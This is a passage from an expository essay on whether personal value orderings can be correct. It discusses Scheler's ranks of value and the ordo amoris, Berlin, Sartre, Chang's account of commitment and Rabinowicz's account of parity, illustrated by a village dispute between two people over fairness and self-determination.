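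But other specifications would also remove the conflict. Ben could say that fairness only means that nobody pays for what they didn't choose, which would make option B fair. Ana will object that this gives up too much of what fairness is about. She then seems to be weighing the two values after all, though Richardson would say she is asking which specification fits better with her other beliefs. The two descriptions are hard to separate, because those beliefs presumably include some about how much fairness matters.

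An ordering can still serve as a summary here. If Ana nearly always narrows self-determination when it conflicts with fairness, it is reasonable to say she puts fairness first. If she sometimes narrows one and sometimes the other, a ranking would misdescribe her. A list of her specified values would then be more accurate but less useful in new situations. For example, "Everyone helps pay for the cable" is closer to a norm than to a value, and it wouldn't help her draw up a holiday rota.

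### Can an ordering be correct?

Even if Ana has an ordering, it may be mistaken. The German philosopher Max Scheler thought that values have an objective order, which people discover by feeling and loving rather than by calculation. In *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (1913–1916), he distinguished four ranks, from lowest to highest: pleasure and pain; vital values such as health and vigour; spiritual values such as beauty, truth and justice; and the holy.

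Scheler held that people grasp the rank of a value directly, when they prefer it to another, but he also gave five signs that a value is higher:

- It lasts longer, as love does compared with a passing enjoyment.
- People can share it without dividing it. Two people have to split a loaf of bread, but both can take in the whole of a painting.
- It depends less on other values. A tool's usefulness, for example, depends on the worth of what it is for.
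- It brings deeper satisfaction.
- It is less tied to a particular kind of creature. Pleasure exists only for beings with senses, but Scheler thought that moral values didn't depend on having them.

Scheler took the phrase *ordo amoris*, or "order of love", from a tradition that goes back to Augustine, who defined virtue as rightly ordered love. Scheler used it to mean both the correct order of what deserves to be loved and the order in which a particular person actually loves things. He considered the second the key to that person's character, and it is close to a psychologist's idea of a value system. A person's actual order can differ from the correct one, as when someone ruins his health for the pleasure of drinking.

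Even if Scheler is right, his ranks are too broad to settle the argument in the village, because he counts justice as a spiritual value and self-determination probably belongs at the same level. A higher value also isn't always more urgent, since hungry people reasonably look for food before beauty. Nicolai Hartmann, who developed Scheler's theory, therefore distinguished a value's height from its strength, and thought that offences against lower values were often more serious than offences against higher ones.

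Surveys don't support Scheler's order as a description of what people care about. In Schwartz and Bardi's cross-national averages, hedonism ranked above tradition, which includes respect for religion. Scheler could reply that most people's loves are in the wrong order. But if he can dismiss every contrary preference this way, people's feelings can't do much to confirm his order either.

People who agree that there is a correct order can also disagree about what it is. In January 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, cited the *ordo amoris* to defend his government's policy on foreign aid. He said that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, their community and their country, and only then consider the rest of the world. In a letter the following month, Pope Francis wrote that people discover the true order by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan and on a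 love open to everyone.

### Orderings as commitments

Berlin agreed with Scheler that values are objective, at least in the sense that people from very different cultures can recognise them as ends worth living for. But he saw no objective order among them. In his view, people must choose between ultimate values, though their choices reflect ways of thinking that are deeply part of who they are. Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil who had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying at home with his mother. If there is no rational ranking of the two, the pupil decides which comes first for him by choosing.

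Taken to the extreme, this view makes orderings arbitrary. If fairness comes first only because Ana chose to put it there, she could put it last tomorrow and be no more mistaken than before. She also couldn't say anything to persuade Ben. Berlin and Williams would reject this version, since they think people can give good reasons for finding one value more important in a particular case.

Chang leaves less to choice. She distinguishes the reasons people find from the reasons they create by committing themselves. Commitment has a role only when the reasons people find don't settle the choice, as when two options are on a par. Someone who commits herself to music then has a reason to stay with it that another person with the same talents may lack. This also answers the problem of the clarinettist who keeps switching careers, because her commitment gives her a reason not to start switching.

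In Włodek Rabinowicz's account, one thing is better than another if preferring it is rationally required, and two things are on a par if preferring either one is rationally permissible. If we extend this account from options to values, an ordering can be wrong even when there is no single right one. Someone who put punctuality above human life would be mistaken, but Ana's and Ben's orderings might both be permissible.
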